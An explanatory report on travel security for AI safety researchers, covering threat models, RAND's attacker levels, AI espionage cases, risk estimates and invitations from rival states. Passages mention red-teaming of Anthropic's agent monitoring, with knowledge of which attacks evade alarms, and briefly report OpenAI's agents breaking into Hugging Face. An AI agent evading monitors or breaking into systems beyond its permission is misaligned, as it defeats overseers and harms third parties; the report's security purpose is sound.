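# Travel security for AI safety researchers: risks abroad and how to prepare for them

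## What changes when an AI safety researcher travels

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour, and how to prevent it. Much of their work is testing the most capable AI models, often before release, and checking how well developers guard and supervise their systems. They travel often to conferences, workshops and government talks around the world, and some of them carry knowledge that foreign intelligence services and rival companies want. Travel security is what they and their employers can do before, during and after a trip to protect that knowledge and the researchers themselves.

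AI safety researchers work under very different conditions. Safety staff at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google see unreleased models and their company's defences from the inside. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models, sometimes before release. One nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Some governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that the institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Academics study the same models from universities and often write papers with evaluators. Policy researchers, many at small nonprofits, advise governments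 on what to do about the results.

AI safety researchers vary widely in the security support they can call on. OpenAI employs specialists in physical security and insider risk, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026. METR allows only approved software on its computers and monitors its logs for signs of a compromised account, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). A policy researcher at a three-person nonprofit may have a personal laptop and nobody to ask. U15 and Universities Canada's *Travel security guide for university researchers and staff* (2019) advises travellers to consult their IT department before leaving and to notify it at once if a device goes missing. This is sound advice, but researchers without an IT department can't follow it.

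People who work outside large companies are targeted too. In May 2025 someone posing as a US State Department official sent Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, a spear-phishing message, a deceptive message written for one chosen person to install malware or steal a login. Investigators suspected Russian intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Chatham House analyst targeted in phishing attack*. In another campaign, hackers used more than 100 web domains to try to steal the logins of at least a dozen people, as ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reported. Analysts at Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found errors suggesting that the attackers had used AI to pick targets and write messages. If so, attackers can now pursue, with little effort, people who would once not have been worth their time.

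### The threat model

How much a traveller should worry depends on their threat model, a description of what they want to protect, from whom, how they could lose it, and how bad the loss would be. *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights nonprofit, introduces the idea with the example of locking a bike. Suppose someone leaves a bike outside a railway station. Passing thieves could cut the lock or unbolt the front wheel, and the owner would have to walk home and pay for a replacement. The owner of a rusty bike buys a cheap lock, while a courier who earns a living on a new one buys a good lock and takes the front wheel inside.

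An evaluator at a small nonprofit might fly abroad to give a talk while testing an unreleased model for an AI company.

- **What she wants to protect:** her test results, the logins that reach the model, and the bare fact that her organisation has access. METR puts a model's capabilities, the timing of an evaluation and the developer's name in its most restricted class of information.
- **From whom:** a collector, meaning anyone who gathers information for a foreign state or a competitor, whether an officer, a recruited contact or a hired hacker.
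- **By what routes:** her laptop and phone, her accounts, and her own conversation.
- **At what cost:** a rival learns what is coming and when, and the company may stop trusting her employer with models. With deep enough access, an intruder using her login might get as far as the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever copies them run it.

EFF's version has six questions, because it also asks how likely each loss is, how much trouble the person will go to, and who their allies are. Likelihood matters most for travel. EFF's longer guide, *Your Security Plan*, gives the example that a building could collapse in Stockholm or San Francisco, but the risk is far more serious in San Francisco because of earthquakes. EFF also notes that people misjudge threats, treating some as intolerable however unlikely they are and dismissing others that are quite likely. The evaluator's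 four answers may be the same the day before her flight and the day after it, but the likelihood of each route to a loss changes.

### From the office to the conference hotel

When an AI safety researcher travels abroad, she comes under another state's rules on whether officers may search her laptop, whether they may demand the password, and whether she may leave. Border agents record the reasons she gives for her visit, and U15 and Universities Canada warn that the local authorities may have access to the phone network. Her own country's laws still apply, even if they conflict with local law. The University of Cambridge's *Travel and conferences* page, for example, states that what researchers present abroad must comply with UK export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries.

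A travelling researcher's devices are no longer in a guarded building. This matters more than it used to because good digital security relies on the device. METR allows logins to most of its services only from computers it has approved in advance, which stops a distant thief who has a stolen password but makes the approved computers more valuable to steal. At the office, those computers are behind a locked door, among colleagues who would notice a stranger, whereas hotel staff have keys to the room. U15 and Universities Canada mention travellers who returned to their rooms and found people going through their belongings, and advise treating any device that has been out of sight as compromised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) favours bringing evaluators into a company's offices partly for a similar reason, since a building allows escorts, company-managed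 devices and secure review rooms, which remote access does not.

Travel also makes a researcher easier to find. Conference organisers publish her name, her subject, and the day and room of her talk, usually weeks ahead, and it is often easy to guess her hotel from the venue. At home, someone gathering intelligence on her would have to learn her habits. Her social media and research profiles show her collaborators, her opinions and perhaps her family. U15 and Universities Canada add that a foreign government can combine those profiles with her visa application to judge how interesting she is before she boards her flight.

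If something goes wrong, a traveling researcher's colleagues are far away and probably asleep. METR's systems prompt staff to confirm unfamiliar logins and escalate alerts left unresolved after 12 hours. That interval is sensible for people in one city, but a long flight and a night's sleep can use up most of it. A researcher without an IT department may have no escalation process, and the nearest help is a consulate with no expertise in AI.

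A researcher travels to talk to people, and Cambridge warns that ordinary academic contact, at a conference or on a placement, gives a hostile state an easy route to her. Anyone at a poster session can ask what she is working on, so it is a good setting for elicitation, which means drawing out information through ordinary conversation without asking for it openly. U15 and Universities Canada point out that the person doing it may be a real academic acting under pressure, so checking credentials doesn't rule out elicitation.

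Even a denial can help reveal confidential information. One mistake METR warns its staff about is confirming that they do *not* have access to something. If a stranger asks six evaluators whether they are testing a certain company's next model, and five say no while the sixth says she can't discuss it, the stranger can infer that she is testing it. METR therefore gives staff standard replies to sensitive questions and has them practice these in live, one-to-one mock questioning when they join.

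Except for foreign law, all of these exposures exist at home in some form. A trip concentrates them into a few days, when the traveller is tired and away from colleagues who would notice something odd.

### Several companies' secrets, and a job that involves talking

A chemist at a drug company faces most of this too. But an AI safety researcher may know the secrets of more than one firm, and her work can require her to talk with competitors' employees about subjects a chemist could avoid.

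In 2026, METR alone learned more about several AI companies than an employee of any one of them would normally see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

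Researchers carry some of this knowledge in their memory and cannot leave it behind on a server. Charnock, Williams and colleagues distinguish explicit information, such as a company's research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers think about security problems or where they believe a system is weak. Evaluators pick up tacit knowledge without trying, from overheard conversations and chats with staff. In their paper on external access, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues raise the possibility that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently carry it from one to another. A loaner device, a laptop or phone that an employer issues for one trip and wipes afterwards, does not protect what its user remembers.

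Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners also learn the secrets of many institutions, and they work under long-established rules. A state must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency designates, partly to protect industrial secrets, and certain senior US bank examiners may not take paid work for a bank they supervised until a year has passed. AI evaluation is only starting to acquire such rules. In METR's four-company exercise, any participant could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators working inside a company might in some respects be a smaller risk than its own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. That seems right about job changes, but it hardly applies to a conference in a foreign city, where an evaluator who has broken no agreement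 still knows a lot.

Researchers can't generally solve the problem by staying silent, because sharing is part of the job. METR eventually publishes much of its methodology so that others can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Experts from rival countries also share what they know. American and Chinese experts have met for years in "track II" talks, which are unofficial discussions outside government channels, and R. David Edelman, a participant, draws on seven years of them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Western analysts who attended the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai wrote up what they had learned about Chinese safety work, for example in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). A researcher who explains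 to a Chinese counterpart how a test for dangerous behaviour works is doing what her funders hope for, but if she adds, even in the same sentence, which unreleased model failed it, she has probably broken a contract.

### Suspicion in both directions

Western companies worry about spying from several sources. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), described a threat from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists insiders among the most significant risks to model weights and describes most technology companies' background checks as insufficient. According to Mint, some Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness, though China supplies much of the world's top AI talent.

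Beijing, in turn, fears that its own researchers will take China's know-how abroad. One contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, refers to Beijing's growing preoccupation with leaks of technology and know-how. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that the government now requires some AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they go abroad.

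When a Chinese safety researcher talks with people at a Western workshop, her hosts may suspect her of collecting information, and officials at home may suspect her of giving it away in the same conversation. Her threat model has to include the Chinese government, and so does that of any Western colleague whose emails might get her into trouble.

### What is on the record

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages on the company's AI infrastructure to benefit China. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and the single count alleges illegal interception of speech, not spying for a foreign government. The same month US authorities arrested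 a man they accuse of following and intimidating an employee of the data company Palantir on Russia's behalf, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*. Chinese rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the authorities impose exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, on citizens they consider a danger to "industrial or technological" security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

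The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted roughly 2,900 attempts by foreign entities to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700, while reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. These figures cover defence contractors and universities with security clearances and do not separate out AI, so they are only loosely relevant here.

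Much of the most vivid material comes from anonymous sources. One member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, which use romance or sex to get information from a target or gain a hold over them, had nearly doubled in a year, but the estimate came without a starting number. The accounts of company warnings to staff and of Beijing's approval system for AI researchers also come from anonymous sources. Anonymity is normal in reporting on espionage and does not make these accounts false, and a second person confirmed one Google engineer's story of a suspicious approach. Some of the material is weaker than it looks, though. Mint's story opens with a spy befriending an OpenAI employee at a playground, but this is a scenario from the company's training sessions.

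The well-documented cases also have little to do with travel. Ding and Alfozan were accused of acting as insiders at their own employers, while U15 and Universities Canada describe hotel-room intruders without giving names, dates or places. So far, these examples include no public court case in which an AI safety researcher lost secrets while travelling.

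## Working out what a traveller holds and who might want it

An AI safety researcher listing what she could lose on a trip should include what she knows as well as her files. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, suggest asking of any valuable know-how how large it is, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders could infer it. For travel, where it is kept matters most, because she can leave her laptop at home but will still carry whatever she remembers.

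### What there is to take

Logins that lead to model weights or source code are the most valuable things on the list, and usually the easiest to leave behind. Nobody carries the weights of a leading model, because they take up terabytes, but a traveller can carry a login to the servers that hold them. An earlier report on protecting weights, RAND (2024), lists keeping them only on servers, never on laptops, among the measures for the second-lowest of its five security levels. A state or criminal group with the weights would skip the cost of training, which RAND put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A rival company might prefer the source code, which also helps with building the next model.

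Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most important can be explained in a sentence. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as compact as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A company with plenty of chips would want the next improvement, and a government short of chips might want it more, while a thief with neither chips nor engineers could only sell it.

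Safety researchers may know more of these methods than they realise. Many evaluators build scaffolding, the tools and instructions added to a model to improve its performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolding as an insight that small teams can use cheaply to strengthen publicly available models.

A competitor who sees a rival model's evaluation results before release can bring forward its own launch, and an investor could trade on them. Governments would want them to judge how far ahead another country is. Most of this value disappears on launch day, but notes on how testers got a model to help with something dangerous stay useful to anyone who wants to repeat it.

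AI models now find flaws in software and cryptography, and the people who test this ability can learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. RAND explains that states and other large groups invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software because one flaw works against many targets. A researcher with a list of unfixed flaws is therefore a target for intelligence services and criminals who have no interest in AI safety, and most of the people harmed would be users of the software. The list loses most of its value once users install the fixes.

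Knowledge of a company's defences stays useful longer than a stolen password, because the company can cancel a password in minutes but may have to redesign its monitoring if an outsider learns how it works. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring learned which attacks got through. Knowing the same would save months for a thief planning a break-in or someone hoping to misuse a model without setting off an alarm.

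Researchers who advise governments, or work for their testing bodies, also know about government deliberations, such as which chips a ministry may restrict, what a delegation will concede in talks, and which company a regulator is worried about. Foreign ministries want this information, and so do companies that the rules would bind. In the days around the alleged bugging at OpenAI, the company's executives met government officials in the room where the recorder was, according to prosecutors' filings described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A policy academic who has never signed a confidentiality agreement may have read a draft rule discussed in such a meeting.

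Every traveller has contacts, which show who works with whom. An intelligence collector can use them to choose the next target and write to that person posing as someone they trust. Contacts are worth less than model weights, but exposing them harms other people, who had no say in whether the phone went abroad.

A growing number of people hold such things. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor who checks a company's controls will learn where those controls are weak, and may then fly to the next client. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vendors with access to information as a separate route of attack. They cite the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers used a login stolen from a subcontractor.

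### RAND's five levels of attacker

Many people might want these things, but far fewer could get them. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by what they can spend on a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the scale unchanged.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Who operates at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
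| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
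| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

RAND wrote the scale for attacks on companies, but it applies fairly well to a single traveller. An OC1 attacker could be the passenger in the next seat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in the offices of 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. A researcher editing slides on a train, unlike an office worker, has no colleague to notice the person behind her. An amateur could also afford a tampered USB cable that gives an attacker advanced access to a computer, since these sell for as little as $180.

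Given a few weeks, an OC2 attacker could read a researcher's papers, find out when she is speaking at a conference and send her a message that looks like it came from the organisers. At OC3, a firm of industrial spies working for a competitor could also send someone to the conference, or keep up a false research collaboration for months. An evaluator with pre-release access should probably plan for OC3 on any trip, because a rival company can afford such an attack without a government's help.

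Unlike attackers at lower levels, a state operating at OC4 has legal cover and can intercept communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that countries often get into travellers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers can get to devices left in hotel rooms. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations at this level a year, enough to include targets less important than a company's main servers.

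How well a traveller can resist a state also depends on where she is. RAND mostly assumes in its estimates that a foreign state is working in secret, and it warns that companies will have a much harder time defending themselves if their own country's intelligence services use state power on home soil. The same warning applies to a researcher from a well-defended San Francisco company who travels to a country whose intelligence services do this, at least while she is there.

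A traveller can do almost nothing against OC5 except not have the asset. The measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match to this level include barring some staff from certain trips and possibly having people live on the company's site. Few safety researchers hold anything that would justify such measures, and most would quit if subjected to them.

The scale relies on expert opinion about what each level can do, and that opinion may be out of date. The 2026 report consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, and AI has improved since then. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 had made hacking ability much more widely available, even to people without expertise. In an earlier RAND trial, AI help gave people no statistically significant advantage. An individual with $1,000 may now manage digital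 attacks that the scale places at the professional level. Getting into a hotel room, or keeping up a friendship for six months, has probably not become cheaper to the same degree.

That matters because the workshop's participants were consistently most concerned about human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people. They thought several such attacks were feasible even for the weakest attackers, since they rely on ordinary mistakes.

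### How much theft depends on travel

The best-known recent case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he uploaded about 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

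In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the jury's January verdict on the seven counts of economic espionage. He ruled that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, during the months of copying, that the Chinese government would benefit, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. The seven counts of trade-secret theft stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

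Ding began uploading files in May 2022 from inside Google, using the access his job gave him. He visited the first start-up in China in late 2022, and prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. The trips helped him use what he had taken.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 he plugged a recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room, after using an AI chatbot, through his wife's account, to research how to build it. They say OpenAI's security team found it two days later. They also say cameras had filmed him almost a dozen times that month near the room, which he had no authority to use, and that a newly installed camera then filmed him checking behind the television, according to AP's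 *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

CBS News reported that the FBI arrested Alfozan three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh, and that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him on WhatsApp to join an AI initiative there. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the charge does not accuse him of acting for Saudi Arabia and that his lawyer denies any foreign plot.

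Both men got their access through their jobs, and a ban on attending foreign conferences would not have stopped them. An insider has months of authorised access, whereas a collector abroad has a few days with someone who may be carrying very little. So companies may well lose less information through travel than through insiders, and a company with money for only one programme should probably spend it on insider controls.

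Losses abroad, though, may be less likely to come to light than losses at home. Google's network carried Ding's uploads and OpenAI owned the cameras, so investigators had records to work from. If someone copies a phone in a hotel room, or a researcher says too much at dinner, there may be no record. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

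How reassuring the lack of known cases is depends on how often losses abroad become public, and nobody has measured that rate. Suppose that one loss in 20 becomes public, a rate invented for illustration. If 20 travelling researchers had lost secrets, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of seeing no public case. If half of all losses became public, the chance that even five would all stay hidden would be about 3%, so the lack of known cases would be much more reassuring. Poor detection makes a large hidden problem possible, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Insiders at home also go unnoticed; Ding's copying lasted about a year.

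Better counting of incidents would help. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda, drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. It ranks a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and trusted systems for sharing incident reports among AI companies, the wider industry and government second. Protocols for auditing AI companies rank seventh. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper with it in mind. Travel is not among the top ten areas, which fits the view that it is a side channel. Sharing reports of suspicious events on trips could show whether that view is right.

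### Putting numbers on a trip

A traveller can still compare her options before anyone has good data. The usual formula is:

risk = chance of being targeted × chance of success if targeted × harm if it succeeds

In this example, three people fly to the same week-long conference with their everyday laptops and phones. The first is an interpretability researcher at an AI company, who studies what happens inside a model and whose login gives access to its weights. The second is an evaluator at a nonprofit with access to an unreleased model, and the third is a policy academic who advises a ministry. All the numbers below are invented for illustration, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

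| Traveller | Targeted | Success | Harm | Risk | Harm with the asset at home | Risk with the asset at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | 2% | 20% | 1,000 | 4.0 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Evaluator | 3% | 30% | 400 | 3.6 | 150 | 1.35 |
| Policy academic | 4% | 40% | 20 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.08 |

An attack on the company researcher is the least likely to succeed because a security team manages her laptop, but it would do the most harm because of what her login gives access to. The academic, who has a personal computer and a public profile, is the easiest to attack and has the least to lose.

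In the last two columns, the researcher and the evaluator take loaner devices that cannot reach the model, and the academic takes a phone without her contacts and old email. This reduces the harm term. The chance of being targeted stays the same, at least at first, because a collector can't see what was left at home. The chance of success hardly changes either, since someone may still copy the loaner or get the traveller talking, but will get much less from it. If collectors came to expect empty laptops, they might eventually stop trying, and the chance of being targeted would fall too.

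The company researcher is the biggest risk when travellers carry their everyday devices, but the evaluator is by far the biggest when they leave the assets at home. Much of what she holds is in her memory, such as the results she saw last week and the gaps she found in a company's monitoring. A loaner device therefore protects her less than it protects the others, and deciding in advance what to say protects her more.

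These rankings depend on guesses. If each of the evaluator's three numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, her risk of 3.6 could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 97, and the academic's 0.32 could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 9. The ranges overlap so much that the table doesn't reliably show which risk is greater. An employer that used such scores to decide who may travel would be relying mostly on its own guesses.

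Comparing the same person with and without a precaution works better, because the uncertain chance of being targeted cancels out. If the evaluator leaves the unreleased model's files and logins at home, the estimated harm if she is targeted falls from 400 points to 150. That cuts her risk by 62.5%, whether her chance of being targeted is 3% or 0.03%. The result still depends on guesses about harm, but she and her employer know far more about the possible harm than about the plans of foreign intelligence services.

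The likelihood of being targeted matters again when a precaution is burdensome. A week without access to the model may delay a report, for example. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed most about measures that slow people down. They mostly agreed on how much protection such measures give and how burdensome they are, but argued about whether a particular organisation's secrets justified the burden.

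The formula also covers only one trip, so it misses the risk that frequent travellers accumulate. At a 3% chance per trip, someone who takes ten trips a year has about a 26% chance of being targeted at least once. It also treats a tiny chance of a disaster as equal to a near-certain nuisance with the same average loss. A company can't get stolen weights back, so it may reasonably be stricter about logins than the average loss alone would justify.

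### Whether nationality and family abroad should count

Some employers would add the traveller's country of origin as a fourth consideration. The best argument for this concerns coercion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include extortion among the ways to get at secrets, and note that it can extend to threats against family members. A state can threaten a researcher's parents much more easily if they live in its territory. In the formula, this raises the chance of success, but it is not evidence that she is disloyal. A threat might even suggest that she is loyal, since a state would not need to threaten someone who was willing to spy for it.

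Pressure can also be friendly. Prosecutors say the Saudi royal messaged Alfozan, "Saudi needs you more than the US!" An appeal like this works best on someone who already hopes to go home. Many people working abroad hope to do so, and nearly all of them take no confidential material with them.

Using nationality as a filter casts suspicion on many innocent people and can still miss leakers. Imagine a company of 2,000 people, 500 of whom have close family in a rival state, where three employees will leak secrets, two of them from the 500. Someone in that group is six times as likely to leak as a colleague outside it, but 498 of the 500 are innocent, and a company that watched only that group would miss the third leaker. These numbers are invented, and they favour the case for suspicion.

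The United States has tried something like this filter. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft that benefited China. Prosecutors also charged a number of university scientists, many of them of Chinese descent, largely over undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding. Several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and acknowledged that the programme had contributed to a perception that officials treated people with ties to China differently.

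The Ding case shows why it is still tempting to assume that a state is behind a theft. Ding stole from Google, hid two Chinese ventures from it and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge found that prosecutors had not proved the link to the state. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. After Alfozan's arrest, Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national", but the complaint does not explain what Alfozan meant to do with the recordings.

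Nationality is also an unreliable guide to who might be a spy. Two of the spies Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use as examples, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, were Americans in trusted government posts. Hanssen spied for money and Montes because of her political views.

The alternative is to vet people individually, based on what they can access. *AI Security Priorities* calls for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities. At the second-highest of their security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have all staff with access to the most sensitive insights, whatever their nationality, disclose any relationship that could bring a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion. Only the highest level restricts some insights to people within a single country's clearance system, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. This nationality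 rule is a serious drawback in a field that recruits from everywhere, but it covers a small number of secrets that the most capable states would make a top priority.

How much pressure a traveller faces through relatives depends on the trip. A Chinese-born evaluator with parents in Shanghai faces little extra pressure at a workshop in Lisbon, but possibly a lot on a visit home, which may be the trip she most wants to make. Before each trip, her employer could ask every traveller whether anyone close to them lives within reach of the destination's government, and use the answer to decide what they carry and whom they can call. A Chinese company sending a researcher to London could likewise ask whether she has close family there. If people lose projects because of their answers, they will stop answering, and the employer may not find out when someone visits their parents.

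## Deciding whether to go and what may be discussed

Once an AI safety researcher knows what sensitive information and access she has and who might want it, she can consider what a particular trip requires of her. Suppose the evaluator with access to an unreleased model is invited to a workshop in Shanghai. She could accept, decline, send a colleague, suggest meeting in a third country, or join by video.

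### Five ways to answer an invitation

A researcher who attends a workshop in person can have informal conversations that nobody records. A Chinese counterpart may tell her things over lunch that he would never put in an email, and she can get some sense of whether he speaks for himself or for an institution. But she will be subject to the host country's laws, her laptop could be searched, copied or stolen at the hotel, and she will carry any sensitive information she remembers.

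Sending a colleague in the invited researcher's place works best if the colleague knows less. Someone who never had access to an unreleased model can't reveal its results, even when tired or skilfully questioned, but a more junior colleague with the same access offers no added protection. The briefing needs care, because telling the colleague not to mention a particular model reveals that it exists. The organisation also loses the invited researcher's expertise and, more importantly, her relationship with her foreign counterparts, since trust between researchers in rival countries tends to be personal.

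Meeting in a third country, such as Singapore, puts both sides out of reach of each other's police and border officers, which greatly helps a researcher who fears detention or a search. It protects much less against intelligence collectors, who can travel there too. Export law still applies, since it depends partly on who receives the information. Some Chinese researchers would also need their government's permission to attend.

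A researcher who joins by video call doesn't have to take herself or her devices abroad. She can read from approved slides while a colleague watches the chat. But she can't see who else is in the room, and anyone there can record every word and go through the transcript later. She also misses the corridor conversations, where the most useful exchanges and the worst slips tend to happen. Video is probably the better choice for a formal talk, but a poor one for getting to know the people who run a foreign lab's safety team.

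Declining an invitation avoids the risks of that trip, but the harm it does is easy to overlook because it falls on the field as a whole. Each refusal is sensible by itself, but after enough of them, researchers in two countries no longer know whom to call. A refusal can also reveal information. For example, if a researcher attends the same workshop every year and pulls out a month before her company's launch, a careful observer may guess why.

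Sometimes it is best to postpone a trip until after a model launches, when the researcher's evaluation results have lost most of their value. An organisation can plan for this by keeping a private calendar of when each person's most sensitive knowledge will stop being sensitive.

Before deciding, she should check that the invitation is what it appears to be. Export Compliance Daily's *US Warns of Rising Export Control Risks for Academia, Researchers* describes guidance from American security agencies that lists unsolicited offers of paid international conference engagements and unusually lucrative incentives among the warning signs. The agencies cite a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients, and turned out to be a front for China's military. An unsolicited invitation is a weak warning sign in AI safety, where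 organisers routinely pay for speakers they have never met. An invitation that is vague about who is paying or who else will attend is more worrying. She can ask another listed speaker about it, using an address she already has.

The final decision should rest with someone who knows both what sensitive information the traveller holds and what the trip is for. A security officer will tend to refuse because he gets the blame for a leak but no credit for a successful workshop. The traveller will tend to favour going, especially if the conference is in an appealing place.

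### Why researchers from rival states meet

The best reason to accept some risk is that rival states may need to cooperate on AI safety, which requires people from each side to talk. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, in places including Venice and Beijing, to agree on statements about the most serious risks and how to address them. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore. The resulting research agenda, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, does not bind governments. It divides technical work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment.

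*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples of Cold War cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The two countries also worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

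AI researchers don't always need to travel to cooperate, since co-authors can work by email. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook the UK as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. The case for meeting in person is stronger for people trying to work out what a rival would accept, or whether its researchers mean what they write, though nobody seems to have measured how much meeting helps.

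The topics researchers discuss matter as much as whether they meet. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in an area could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They apply these tests to four kinds of work.

Verification, which means checking claims about an AI system such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, appears to be one of the safer areas. Checking a claim that both sides have already heard reveals little new and doesn't make the model more capable. Governments can also limit what inspectors see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries may fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector in a data centre might notice how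 its security works, and a partner might build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or good practice for companies' safety frameworks, are the other safer area to discuss, because they mostly contain what all parties already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests.

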